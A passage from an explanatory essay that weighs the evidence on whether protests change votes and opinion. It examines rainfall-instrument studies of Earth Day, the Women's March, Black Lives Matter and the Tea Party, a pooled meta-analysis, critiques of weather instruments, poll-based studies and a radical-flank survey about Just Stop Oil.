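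The birth-defect result is statistically much stronger. A baby born between 1980 and 1988 was more likely to have a recorded abnormality if its county had been wet on Earth Day. The usual rate was about 1 in 100, and 4 millimetres of rain added roughly one case per 1,000 births. Hungerman told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that the size of the results had surprised him.

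This result is hard to interpret. The proposed explanation is that rain made for a poorer Earth Day, which weakened local environmental effort, left surroundings dirtier and so harmed babies' health. Each step should weaken the effect, yet relative to normal variation between counties, the effect on birth defects is 50% larger than the effect on carbon monoxide. Unmeasured pollution, for instance in drinking water, could explain the difference. So could an unrelated regional pattern that happened to match that day's rainfall, such as differences in how carefully hospitals recorded abnormalities. Rain on other days in April 1970 did not predict birth defects, which makes a coincidence less likely, but the size of the effect is still hard to believe.

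The largest gap is at the start of the chain. Nobody counted attendance county by county, so Hungerman and Moorthy had to rely on a 1973 survey of 1,300 young adults, which asked whether they had ever joined a demonstration, protest, march or sit-in. Only 48 of them, under 4 percent, named one in 1970, though at least 10 percent of people that age had probably taken part in Earth Day. Many of the 48 may have meant the anti-war protests across campuses that May. A larger survey of volunteering on more recent Earth Days gave similar results, but it can't show who stayed at home in 1970.

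So the study links rain on Earth Day to later outcomes without convincingly linking rain to turnout, and no one can use it to work out the effect of each participant. In *When do protests affect policy?*, Gelman would read every rainfall study as a correlation between rain and later outcomes. On that reading, the Earth Day results are decent evidence that something about the day had a lasting effect on people who were at school in 1970.

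### Choosing the weather for the Women's March

More than three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. In *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, Larreboure and González (2021) first tried the Tea Party study's method, which relied on rain to predict attendance. Rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March, and if anything wet counties had slightly larger marches. The march was about six times the size of the Tea Party rallies, and its participants may have been determined enough to turn out in the rain.

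The method works only if weather predicts attendance (the "first stage"), so Larreboure and González assembled 50 measures of the day's weather and selected among them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises a model for every variable it uses, so that variables with little predictive power drop out. The only measure left was how warm the county was compared with a normal January day. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure reduced the share of residents who attended by 0.43 percentage points, from an average of about 1 percent.

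If the 50 variables searched were independent and none had any real effect, there would still be a 92 percent chance that at least one passed the usual 5 percent test. But luck is probably not the main problem here. The link between temperature and attendance is about four times its standard error, far more than that test requires, and the temperature on the same date in each of the six previous years did not predict attendance in 2017.

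The direction of the link is harder to explain, because warm weather *reduced* attendance. Larreboure and González suggest that people used a mild winter day for other outdoor activities. They may be right, but if the algorithm had found that cold weather kept people at home, that would have been even easier to explain, so their explanation doesn't test the result. Also, an unusually warm January day in one county is usually warm for hundreds of miles around. Larreboure and González allowed for this in their standard errors and re-ran the analysis without each state in turn. Most results barely changed, although leaving out California made the effects larger.

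Each additional 1 percent of a county's residents at the Women's March raised female candidates' share of the county vote in the 2018 House election by an estimated 10 percentage points. For candidates from all under-represented groups (women and ethnic minorities), the estimated gain was 13 points, with a standard error of 5.6, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24. Most of that gain went to white women. Turnout rose by an estimated 1.5 percent of residents.

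Larreboure and González's estimate of 12.95 points measures vote share, while the Tea Party study's 12.59, which they call remarkably similar, measures votes per protester. The comparable Tea Party figure for vote share is 18.81 points. Larreboure and González also report about three extra votes per marcher, roughly a quarter of the Tea Party study's 12.59.

The bigger question is how to interpret a rise in women's vote share, since it depends on whether women are running. In most House races each party has a single candidate, so women's share in a county is zero if two men are running and may jump to half if one party nominates a woman. Larreboure and González found that women in both parties gained by similar amounts, while the Democrats' total share didn't change. It seems much more likely that places with bigger marches had more women running than that nearly equal numbers of voters crossed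 party lines in each direction.

The march could have caused that too. Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* compared places by their distance from a march, without using the weather. More conservative women ran in Republican primaries near the protests, but they didn't win. Democratic women ran and won whether or not a march had taken place nearby. If Moresi is right, nearby marches did little to help the women who entered Congress in 2019, though the marches may still have encouraged the Democratic Party nationally.

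Another weather study of the same march, *Did the Women's March Work?* (2019), uses the Democrats' gain in 2018 as its electoral outcome. That is arguably the more natural choice for a protest held the day after Trump took office, and Larreboure and González found no effect on it. They reply that women's rights were the most common motive among marchers surveyed, with politics eighth out of 13. Both outcomes are defensible, which is a reason to be careful with a headline that depends on picking one.

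They also calculated how much of the link between temperature and the vote would have to bypass attendance before their estimated effects were no longer clearly different from zero. The share is 18 percent for the most fragile of their three main outcomes and nearly half for the other two. Local newspapers covered the march about equally in warm and cold counties, so temperature probably did not affect the vote through press coverage.

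Each additional marcher at the 2017 Women's March was associated with 1.1 additional marchers in January 2018, compared with 0.8 for the Tea Party protests over the same interval. The Women's March figure is odd because total attendance had roughly halved. Perhaps the people whose attendance depended on the weather were unusually good recruits. Or perhaps the colder counties were already more inclined to protest, in which case the estimated effects on votes would also be too high.

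### Black Lives Matter and the rain in April

After George Floyd's death on 25 May 2020, between 15 and 26 million Americans joined protests, and about 40 percent of counties had at least one. In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios studied how these protests affected the presidential election that November. The data cover 3,053 counties, protests from 26 May to 7 June, and three presidential elections (Dolan 2026, *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash but ultimately shifted*).

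The main estimate is that the Democratic share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in counties with a protest, relative to similar counties without one. King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact on US* (2025) quotes Klein Teeselink as saying that the movement may have decided the election. An effect of this size makes that arithmetically possible. In a county with 100,000 voters, moving 1.2 percent of them from Trump to Biden changes the gap by 2,400 votes, so five such counties would have been enough to account for Biden's margin of about 12,000 votes in Georgia.

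In the 2025 revision of the rainfall analysis, protest by an additional 1 percent of residents raised the Democratic vote share by 3.3 points (standard error 0.6). Some summaries quote 5.6 points, which may come from an earlier version. Turnout did not change significantly, and surveys suggest that some people changed their views on race. In the Tea Party study, by contrast, nearly all the gain came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

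The estimate of 3.3 is much lower than the Tea Party figure of 18.81, partly because of the method. Klein Teeselink and Melios let the change in a county's vote depend partly on the changes in neighbouring counties. Without this step, the estimated effect is 11.9 points. In their 2022 working paper, they concluded that the conventional method overstates the effect by a factor of three. The Tea Party and Women's March studies both used the conventional method, and dividing their estimates by three would bring them much closer to 3.3. But the correction may remove some of a march's real effect, because people in neighbouring counties can hear about the march and vote differently as a result.

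The placebo tests are a more serious problem. Klein Teeselink and Melios repeated the analysis with rain from nine other periods, and six gave significant results. Chance alone would produce one or more only a little over a third of the time. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, before George Floyd's death, had nearly as large an effect as rain during the protests.

They reply that part of this may come from persistence in the weather. If the places that were unusually wet in early May were also wet in early June, rain in the first period would be a proxy for rain in the second. There is surely some persistence, but the correlation between the two periods would have to be almost perfect to explain the result. If it were 0.3, the placebo effect should be about 0.3 times the real one, not nearly equal to it. Putting rain from both periods into the same regression would settle the matter, because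 if they are right, the earlier rain should then stop predicting the vote. Until someone shows that it does, the rainfall estimate is weak evidence that the protests changed votes.

The comparison of counties with and without protests doesn't use rain, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But like other difference-in-differences estimates, it assumes that both groups of counties would have followed the same trend if there had been no protests. Many American suburbs were already moving towards the Democrats before 2020. If they were also more likely to hold a protest, some of the 1.2 to 1.8 points would have appeared anyway.

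### Adding the studies together

In 2025 the blogger Michael Dickens combined the natural experiments on protest into a single estimate. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, in 2024 and that he would prefer to find that protests work. He also published his code and reported several versions of the analysis that weaken his result.

Dickens's main estimate is that an additional 1 percent of the population protesting raises the vote share by 11.95 percentage points (standard error 4.00). It is based on only two studies, one of the Tea Party and one of the Women's March. The Tea Party estimate is 18.81 points (standard error 7.85). The Women's March estimate is 9.62 points (standard error 4.47), which Dickens took from the most conservative of Larreboure and González's checks. He left out Black Lives Matter because of the failed placebo tests, Earth Day because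 the study didn't measure votes, and Wasow's rainfall estimate because it concerned violent protest.

A pooled estimate gives more weight to studies with smaller standard errors, so about three quarters of the 11.95 comes from the Women's March study, which has the machine-chosen instrument and the puzzle about who was on the ballot. The pooled number also has no clear unit, because the Women's March study measures votes for women of either party and the other study measures votes for the party the protesters favoured. The average would have been much lower if the Women's March outcome had been the Democratic vote share.

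Researchers may also have studied other protests, found no effect and not published the result. The standard tests for publication bias compare many studies of different sizes, and there are only two here. Dickens instead added a hypothetical study for each published one, with the same standard error and an effect of zero, and pooled all four. He did the same for the versions of the analysis that include Black Lives Matter.

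| Studies pooled | Points per 1 percent protesting (standard error) | With imagined null results |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party and Women's March | 11.95 (4.00) | 6.43 (4.01) |
| Plus Black Lives Matter, adjusted for neighbouring counties | 7.89 (3.91) | 2.79 (1.55) |
| Plus Black Lives Matter, unadjusted | 11.89 (2.32) | 6.23 (3.05) |

With the two hypothetical null studies added, the estimate of 6.43 is only 1.6 times its standard error, so the data no longer rule out zero. The real effect isn't necessarily 6.43, because nobody knows how many null results are unpublished, if any. But two null studies of ordinary quality would be enough to make a clear result uncertain. A single additional study changes the headline estimate by anything from almost nothing to 4 points, depending on how one treats the neighbouring counties.

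Dickens's model also implies that a nonviolent protest has almost no chance of losing votes, though he warns against taking this literally. That chance depends on how much the effect varies from protest to protest, which two studies are too few to estimate. Their results differ by about 9 points, with a standard error on the difference of about 9, so the two protests may have been equally effective, or one may have been several times as effective as the other.

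Dickens is 90 percent confident that protests work in certain contexts, but says it is unclear how far this generalises. All the protests he considered were American, nationwide and very large. He adds that their aims can't have been far outside what many people already accepted. Pooling studies reduces the errors that differ between them, because some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't correct for a feature that every study shares. A hundred more studies of huge American protests might bring the standard error close to zero, but the result would still be an estimate for protests of that kind.

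For a march of 300 people in a city of a million, the pooled figure implies a gain of 0.36 points, but none of the studies examined a march like that. More studies of this design couldn't either, because they compare weather across hundreds of counties and need a protest that takes place in many of them at once.

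## Whether rainfall can isolate the effect of a protest

Both studies in Dickens's average depend on the weather, as do the Earth Day results and the rainfall estimate for the riots of April 1968. If weather affects votes through something other than protest, all of these estimates could be wrong. Jonathan Mellon, a political scientist at West Point, thinks the problem is general. Researchers use weather as an instrument because nobody can control it, but Mellon regards the large number of studies that do so as evidence against the method.

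### A list of 194 other routes

Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025) reviewed 289 studies and counted 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Each one could violate the exclusion restriction by giving rain a way to change the outcome without changing the protest. Some studies use rain to predict protest attendance, while others use it to predict election turnout or farm incomes, and each assumes that rain affects its outcome by a single route. But if rain changes incomes and incomes change votes, that assumption fails for a study of how protest affects votes.

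*It may be time to reconsider weather variables as instruments* (2022), an economics blog post, quotes an earlier version of Mellon's paper, in which he borrows a test from a writer named Cunningham. The link between a good instrument and the outcome should seem ridiculous until someone explains it. The Tea Party study does fairly well on this test, since rain on a Wednesday in April 2009 seems unrelated to an election in November 2010 until one hears about the rallies. Mellon objects that such links are "just not ridiculous enough", because weather affects so much of social life.

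Some of the 194 variables may not be a problem, because a variable matters only if rain changes it and it then changes votes. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) discusses a study that used weather to predict cinema attendance. If rain on Tax Day filled the cinemas, that would matter for the Tea Party study only if the films changed how people voted. A variable also isn't a problem if it is a consequence of the protest, as press coverage would be if newspapers ignored a rally because the crowd was small.

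The count also depends on how much Mellon read. An earlier draft, quoted in Gelman's blog post *Piranhas in the rain*, listed 137 variables from 185 studies. A longer list doesn't mean any particular estimate is more biased. To assess bias, Mellon used sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a second route would have to be to overturn a result. He found that many of the routes on his list were strong enough to overturn numerous published findings.

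Gelman's post adds that if weather really had dozens of large effects, they would constantly interfere with one another, and no study could find a stable effect of any one of them. It's therefore hard to believe in all of them, and some of the 194 links on Mellon's list may be as doubtful as the instruments he criticises. But that doesn't help the protest studies much. The exclusion restriction is doubtful if the links are real, and if many are false, then researchers can easily find effects of weather that don't exist, which could include the effect on votes.

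### What one wet day can do

Many of the best-known ways rain could affect outcomes other than through protest require a wet season rather than a single wet day. Researchers have used rainfall to study whether poor harvests lead to civil war, on the assumption that rain affects fighting only through income. One objection, raised on the World Bank blog Development Impact, is that a heavy rainy season also affects transport. In Zambia, floods can cut off whole districts for months, and bad weather makes it hard to assemble large groups. A single day's rain has little effect on a harvest or a road network. It could still be a sign of a wet climate, but the Tea Party study mostly avoids that problem by comparing counties with a similar usual chance of rain.

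Rain over a few weeks is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Mellon points out in a draft that studies of election-day rain often adjust for a place's normal weather on that date but not for its weather over the past week or month. Studies of protests can have the same problem. Madestam and colleagues note that rain on one day tends to go with rain on the next, but they don't adjust for rain in the weeks around Tax Day. This is probably a minor concern for the Tea Party study, since two wet weeks in April 2009 seem unlikely to have influenced votes nineteen months later. It's a bigger concern for the Black Lives Matter study, in which rain before the protests predicted the vote nearly as well as rain during them.

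A wet day might most obviously change people's mood. But *the mysterious inefficacy of weather* (2015), a blog post by a psychologist, reports that researchers have largely failed to detect an effect of everyday weather on mood, although most people are convinced there is one. Gaurav Sood, whose comments Gelman's post reproduces, adds that surveys on the subject are flawed because bad weather changes who is at home to answer. To bias the Tea Party estimate, gloom from one wet Wednesday would still have to affect people at the following year's election. If it turned voters against the party in power, it would have hurt the Democrats in wet counties, making the estimate too low.

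The cinema study raises two more possible problems: people who skip a film to enjoy the sunshine may see it the next weekend, and studios may choose release dates using better forecasts than researchers have. Neither seems to have been a problem on Tax Day. The date was fixed, so organisers couldn't avoid the rain. The 2010 rallies were smaller in counties where it had rained in 2009, and they would have been larger if people who missed a wet rally had gone to a later one instead.

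The two remaining routes, which Madestam and colleagues named themselves, are that rain could have made rallies duller or kept reporters away. Both seem entirely possible for a single day of rain, and unlike mood or harvests, both affect votes through the rally. If a miserable rally won fewer votes than a cheerful one with the same attendance, the rally still mattered. But the study's estimate of the effect of crowd size would then include the effect of the crowd's morale.

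### Dividing by 0.082

We can work out how much such a route would distort the Tea Party estimate. With a single instrument:

estimate = true effect + (effect of rain on votes by other routes ÷ effect of rain on attendance)

Rain reduced attendance by 0.082 percent of residents. Suppose it also reduced the Republican share of the vote by 0.5 percentage points through some route other than attendance. The study's estimate that each additional percent of residents at a rally raised the Republican share by 18.8 points would then be about 6 points too high (0.5 ÷ 0.082 = 6.1).

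The table repeats the calculation for other values. The effect by other routes is measured in points of vote share in the middle column and in Republican votes as a percentage of residents in the last column.

| Votes lost to rain by other routes | Vote share gained per 1 percent of residents attending | Republican votes per protester |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 points | 12.6 |
| 0.1 points | 17.6 points | 11.4 |
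| 0.25 points | 15.8 points | 9.5 |
| 0.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.5 |
| 1.0 points | 6.6 points | 0.4 |

Dividing by 0.082 multiplies every error by about twelve. If each protester added only one vote, rain that kept 0.082 percent of residents away would reduce the Republican vote by 0.082 percent of residents. If rain also reduced that vote by 0.5 percent of residents in other ways, dividing the total loss by 0.082 would give an estimate of about seven votes per protester instead of one. In the Women's March study, a typical temperature difference changed attendance by 0.43 percent of residents, so the same error would add only about 1.2 votes per protester to the estimate.

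A large sample doesn't solve this problem. With ten times as many counties, Madestam and colleagues could have measured the 0.082 drop far more precisely, but they would still have had to divide by 0.082.

The gap in vote share between wet and dry counties was 1.55 points, with a standard error of 0.69, so if routes other than the rallies accounted for just 0.2 points of it, the rest would no longer be statistically significant. The result for votes as a share of residents would remain significant if those routes accounted for up to about 0.45 points. They would have to account for almost all of that gap (0.96 of 1.04 points) before the best estimate fell to one vote per protester. The rallies therefore probably brought in votes beyond those of the protesters themselves, but the evidence can't distinguish between six extra votes per protester and twelve.

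The half-point error is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. An error of that size would be about a third of the whole gap in vote share. Mood alone could not plausibly cause it, but dull rallies and missing reporters together might.

### One storm, many counties

A storm covers many counties at once, so 2,758 counties contain less evidence than the number suggests. How much less depends on the votes as well as the rain, as one of the readers of *When do protests affect policy?* pointed out. If a county's politics, after the usual adjustments, had nothing in common with its neighbours', a shared storm would do no harm. A standard approximation divides the number of counties by:

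1 + (counties per group − 1) × correlation of rain × correlation of unexplained votes

Suppose the 2,758 counties form groups of 50. If rain and unexplained votes are both identical within each group, the data contain only about 55 independent observations. If the correlation within each group is 0.5 for rain, roughly the figure for weather stations in the South-East, and 0.3 for votes, the data are equivalent to about 330. The groups and the 0.3 are invented, but they show how people using the same map could count a few dozen observations or several hundred, depending on the correlations they assume.

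In *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), an economics working paper, Lind showed that rain can appear to affect political outcomes even when it has no effect. Rain and politics both tend to vary gradually across a map, and any two gradual patterns are likely to match somewhat by chance. Lind simulated data in which rain had no effect. A standard test should then report a significant effect 5 percent of the time, but in the worst cases it did so up to 99 percent of the time. Comparing each place with its own past doesn't necessarily help, because trends over time can also be regional. Lind then compared election turnout in Norway with rain on days when there was no election, and the estimates were spread very differently from what the usual theory predicts.

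His remedy is to adjust for smooth geographic trends, using formulas based on each place's coordinates, so that the comparison relies on local differences in rain. But rainfall from storms also varies smoothly from place to place, so the adjustment removes much of the variation that the researcher wanted to use. The Tea Party study's adjustment for nine divisions of the country was a cruder version of this remedy.

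Another remedy is to test the result against real rainfall maps drawn at random. Cooperman (2017), in *Randomization Inference with Rainfall Data*, did this for a well-known study of how rain affects turnout in American presidential elections. She collected maps of the country's rainfall from 73 years, for election days and for the equivalent days in other years. She then repeatedly substituted randomly drawn maps for the actual election-day rain and recalculated the effect each time. The substituted rain could not have caused the turnout, so the spread of the results shows how large an effect can appear by chance. Because the maps are real, neighbouring counties get rain together as they normally do, and the researcher doesn't need to decide where one storm ends and the next begins. Cooperman found that the effect of rain on turnout was less certain than the conventional standard errors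 implied.

The 627 placebo dates in the Tea Party study follow the same logic, but consecutive days in April often share the same weather, which limits the test. To estimate each county's usual chance of rain from independent days, Madestam and colleagues used only five dates from each April, or 140 in total. If the 627 placebo dates carry about as much information as 140 independent ones, then although 9.1 percent of them exceeded the real result for county vote share, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 percent.

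The placebo results look better for voting as a whole. When Madestam and colleagues averaged their measures of the 2010 vote, only 1.2 percent of the placebo dates had a larger effect, in either direction, than the actual protest date. For their combined measure of policy, which covers conservative scores and retirements, the figure was 10.9 percent, but only 0.4 percent of placebo dates had a larger effect in the predicted direction. Most results also held when the researchers allowed for similarity between counties up to nearly 1,400 miles apart.

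### Why the estimates come out so large

The economist Alberto Alesina once asked a conference why instrumental-variable estimates in political economy were always five times bigger than ordinary ones. Lal and colleagues found that this was only a slight exaggeration. They also examined whether political scientists had correctly measured the uncertainty in their estimates.

Lal and colleagues searched three leading journals from 2010 to 2022 and found 114 articles that relied on an instrument. Only 71 had complete data and code online, and the team could reproduce a main result in 67 of those. As published, about 10 percent of the designs did not show a statistically significant effect. With more reliable methods, that share rose to between 17 and 35 percent, depending on the method.

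Part of the problem is that researchers had overstated the strength of their instruments. Strength is usually measured by the F-statistic, which for a single instrument is the square of the ratio of the first-stage effect to its standard error. A common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10. Many researchers had treated observations from the same region or period as independent, which makes the standard error too small and F too large. After Lal and colleagues corrected this, at least 11 percent of the designs had weak instruments.

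An instrument can also look strong because a researcher tried several versions and kept the one that looked strongest. Sood notes that there is no agreed way to measure rain. Researchers can use the amount, the duration or whether it rained at all, over areas of any size, and he suspects that they choose whichever measure gives the largest first-stage F-statistic.

The Tea Party study does reasonably well by these standards. It isn't among the 67 because it appeared in an economics journal, but its F-statistic is about 16 with standard errors that allow for similarity within states. Attendance also fell clearly when Madestam and colleagues used the amount of rain instead of a threshold, so the results don't depend on one definition of rain. One of the more reliable methods, the Anderson–Rubin test, amounts to testing whether rain has a significant effect on the final outcome when there is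 only one instrument. By that test the effect on votes is significant, although the placebo dates suggest that the published standard error for vote share is somewhat too small.

Imprecision can also make published estimates too large. If rain explains only 4 percent of the variation in attendance, the standard error of the instrumental estimate is about five times that of an ordinary regression, because the variance is divided by 0.04. The estimate then has to be about five times as large to reach significance. If journals prefer significant results, they will tend to publish studies in which chance made the estimate too large. Lal and colleagues think this selection inflates the estimates further but is not the main reason they are large.

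The Tea Party estimates fit the pattern, since they are larger than those from an ordinary regression on the same data. Besides errors in the crowd counts, Madestam and colleagues suggest that the weather may have mattered most in counties with many swing voters, or that rain may have reduced press coverage directly. We can't tell from the gap between the estimates which explanation is right.

### From a dry day to the effect of a rally

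The simple difference in votes between wet and dry counties doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. To conclude that the rallies mattered, we need only assume that rain that day didn't affect votes in ways unconnected to the rallies. This assumption is much weaker than the one behind the estimate of 12.59 votes per protester.

The placebo dates don't test even this weaker assumption. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2023) distinguishes between an instrument that is correlated with other causes of the outcome and one that affects the outcome other than through the treatment. The second problem can arise even when a lottery assigns the instrument. Rain from April 1994 can reveal the first problem, because it shows whether rainy places tend to vote a certain way. It can't reveal much about the second, because any effect of that rain on people's moods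 or plans had worn off long before 2010.

Rain on 1 or 29 April 2009 would provide a better test. Those days were about as far from the election as Tax Day and had the same political climate, but no national rallies. They were also two weeks from Tax Day, so the weather would usually have been different. If rain on those days had also lowered the Republican vote by a point, the rallies could not explain the drop. The Earth Day study passed a check of this kind for attitudes, and the Black Lives Matter study failed one.

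A researcher could also look at counties where nobody had planned a rally. Rain there couldn't have reduced attendance, so any link between Tax Day rain and votes would have to come from something else, such as news from a rally in the next county. Not every county without a recorded rally would qualify, because some had planned rallies that rain cancelled.

Rain on a single day has no obvious way to affect votes except through the rallies, so the Tea Party study remains fairly good evidence that the rallies of 15 April 2009 helped the Republicans. Its estimate of votes per protester is much less certain, because it also depends on crowd counts, assumes that wet rallies were just as lively and well reported as dry ones, and involves dividing by a very small number. The rainfall results for Earth Day, Black Lives Matter and the 1968 riots are weaker evidence.

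Gelman has another reason to distrust the number. In the comments under his post, he writes that instruments are most useful when they resemble something a person might do. His example is mayors putting more police on the streets before an election, which they could also do at other times. Organisers can't control the rain, so to get another hundred people to a march they have to phone them, hire buses or find a better speaker. The people who come for those reasons may differ from the ones who would have come if the day had been dry.

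## Opinion polls before and after protests, and experiments on tactics

Studies that use the weather must link rain to crowd size, and crowd size to votes. Polls taken before and after a protest measure changes in opinion more directly. The largest study of this kind, by Gethin and Pons, covers 14 waves of American protest, and its results are much less encouraging for protesters than the rainfall estimates.

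### Fourteen waves of American protest

Gethin and Pons used the Crowd Counting Consortium's record of about 110,000 American protests and other gatherings between January 2017 and May 2022. They sorted the events by topic and counted a sudden, large rise in protest on one topic as a movement. The 14 movements they identified include the first Women's March, with more than 4 million recorded participants, and the January 2020 protests against a possible war with Iran, with about 12,000. All 14 made liberal demands, so the study offers no evidence about conservative movements such as the Tea Party.

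Most of the opinion data come from Nationscape, a survey that interviewed about 1,000 adults every day from July 2019 to January 2021. For the national event studies, Gethin and Pons compared answers from the six weeks before a movement began with answers from the six weeks after. For the local comparison, they tested whether opinion changed more over six months in counties that had at least one protest in the movement's first 30 days than in other counties. They also allowed for the possibility that opinion in Democratic, Black or highly educated counties was already changing differently.

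That last adjustment greatly reduces the estimated effect, even for online attention. Tweets about the protesters' issue rose by 1.1 standard deviations more in counties with a protest than in the others (a standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure). After the adjustment, the difference was only 0.26. People in places that hold marches about racism or the climate also tend to tweet more about those subjects whenever they are in the news, so a comparison without the adjustment wrongly counts those extra tweets as an effect of the march.

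Gallup's monthly poll asks Americans to name the country's most important problems. More people named the protesters' issue in the month after a movement began, but the increase was gone after three or four months. When no particular event had triggered the movement, the increase was about a third as large and lasted only a month.

The table gives the results for opinions and voting intentions in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

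| Share of respondents who | Nationwide, all movements | Nationwide, movements without a trigger | Protest counties relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an opinion on the issue | +0.7 (0.2) | +0.3 (0.2) | −0.1 (0.3) |
| Take the liberal side | +0.8 (0.2) | −0.2 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.2) |
| Would consider voting for Trump | −0.1 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.4) | +0.1 (0.4) |
| Intend to vote | −0.2 (0.2) | −0.8 (0.3) | −0.3 (0.3) |

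These null results are more informative than the many that come from studies too small to detect an effect. The standard errors are small enough that Gethin and Pons can rule out a change of more than 1 point in policy views in the protest counties. The nationwide rise of 0.8 points in liberal answers is statistically clear, but nearly all of it comes from the protests after George Floyd's death. The fall in the intention to vote after the movements without a trigger might be a backlash, but it appears in only some of those movements and not in the county comparison.

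The voting results cover only five of the 14 movements because the Nationscape survey began in July 2019. The three largest had already taken place: the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives, which called for gun control. Gethin and Pons write that none of the three consistently affected political behaviour, but their April 2024 paper contains no voting results for those three. In the revised version, they add official election returns and still report minimal effects.

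### The exception of 2020

After George Floyd's death, the share of Americans with an opinion on racial issues rose by about 4 points, and so did the share giving liberal answers. The share who intended to vote for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points. No other movement in the study was followed by shifts nearly as large.

It is much less clear that the protests were responsible. Liberal answers rose by 1 to 2 points more in counties with protests than in others, but the difference was statistically significant only in a separate annual survey, and it didn't hold after adjustment for county characteristics. Gethin and Pons cite earlier work by Reny and Newman that found a similar pattern, in which racial attitudes shifted across the country but no more in the areas with the most protest. National television coverage of the marches could explain that pattern, but so could the killing itself, which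 Gethin and Pons accept they can't rule out.

Size alone can't explain the exception, since the three largest movements all had more recorded participants. In the revised paper, Gethin and Pons suggest that "transgressive" protest, which breaks the usual rules, has more impact than orderly demonstrations. But one movement is weak evidence for this. The 2020 protests also followed a filmed killing, took place during a pandemic and received exceptional news coverage, and any of these could explain their impact. Gethin and Pons also find that protests generally provoke a backlash only when they turn violent. If both claims are right, the most effective protests break rules without becoming violent, but we can't tell from a single case where the line between the two is.

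### Why the rainfall studies find more

Some of the disagreement disappears when opinion is separated from voting. The weather-based studies have their strongest results for votes. In *Do protests work*, Dickens also pooled their estimates of how protest affects support for the protesters' goals. The average gain was 2.7 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −2 to 7 points. The weather studies therefore don't establish that protests change what people think, and a null result in the polls doesn't contradict them.

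Estimates of how protest affects votes conflict. The five movements in the voting data had an average of about 570,000 recorded participants, or 0.17 percent of the population, which is close to the turnout at the Tea Party rallies. If each 1 percent of the population protesting shifts vote share by 12 points, as in Dickens's main estimate, movements of that size should have reduced Trump's vote share by about 2 points. The county comparison is consistent with a fall of at most 0.7 points. The lower estimate from the rainfall study of Klein Teeselink and Melios, 3.3 points for each 1 percent protesting, implies a fall of about 0.6 points, just within that limit. Both predicted falls are probably too small, because more than half of the recorded protests have no headcount.

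This comparison is rough because a party can gain vote share through higher turnout, as the Republicans seem to have done after the Tea Party rallies, while the share of people who would consider voting for Trump stays the same. Gethin and Pons found no rise in the intention to vote either, but that is an insensitive measure of turnout, since before a presidential election most people tell pollsters they will vote, including many who won't.

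The polls may also have ended too soon, since they covered six months at most and the Tea Party result appeared after nineteen months. But the annual survey followed opinion for up to three years after four of the movements, including the first Women's March, and the share of liberal answers in protest counties never moved by as much as one percentage point. That should have been long enough to detect at least part of a slow change in opinion.

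What the protesters did afterwards may explain the difference. The Tea Party rallies left behind organisers, donors and local groups that later worked on campaigns. Gethin and Pons point out that many recent movements formed on social media and have no stable leadership. An opinion survey would also not detect a new local group's effect until the group had changed many minds.

Selection probably explains more of the gap than timing does. Gethin and Pons applied one rule to five years of protest and included every movement that met it, even several that most Americans have forgotten. Researchers who use rainfall choose one protest at a time. The Tea Party was an obvious choice because its candidates had already won seats in Congress by the time anyone studied it, but that success also made it unusual. Publication bias adds to this selection. A typical protest could therefore have very little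 effect even if every published estimate were correct.

Outside the United States the results are also mixed. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) summarises a study of Germany by Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in which people were 1.2 percent more likely to report concern about climate change in the 14 days after a climate protest. The fund gives money to disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in such findings, but this one is small enough to be believable. It also fits the American pattern, in which concern rises for a while and then fades, though a two-week window can't show whether the German increase lasted.

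Gethin and Pons list other foreign studies, with mixed results. Several movements, including Spain's 15M protests against austerity, seem to have helped the party closest to them in local results. Researchers found that protest reduced support for democracy or trust in the state in Egypt after the fall of Mubarak and in several African countries. Protesters might regard lower trust in a bad government as a success, so whether a fall in trust counts as a good result depends on the country.

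### A week on the M25

The movements in Gethin and Pons's data mostly held marches. Some climate groups have blocked roads instead, on the theory that a radical group makes its moderate allies look more reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for any change in support for moderates that results from a radical group's actions. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if the public turns against the whole movement.

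Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP as more radical ones became prominent. But Americans were paying far more attention to civil rights during those years, which alone could have increased donations. "Radical" is also a relative term. In its account of Haines's work, the research group Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's organisation among the radicals.

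Social Change Lab tested the idea on Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas production. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its members stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it, often with only one or two people on each. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so the polling company YouGov could interview 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again from 14 November. The moderate group in the survey was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity.

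Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent between the two surveys. Social Change Lab translates this into 1.75 million people, but it gets that number by applying the increase to the whole population, including children, when the poll covered only adults. A bigger problem is that the annual UN climate summit, COP27, ran from 6 to 18 November, so any change over those two weeks could be a response to the summit.

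For this reason, the main test compares respondents with one another. People who said they had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Each step up the awareness scale was associated with a rise of 0.14 on the identification scale (standard error 0.05) and 0.09 on the support scale (standard error 0.03). The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and corrected for running six tests. The study later appeared in *Nature Sustainability* as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

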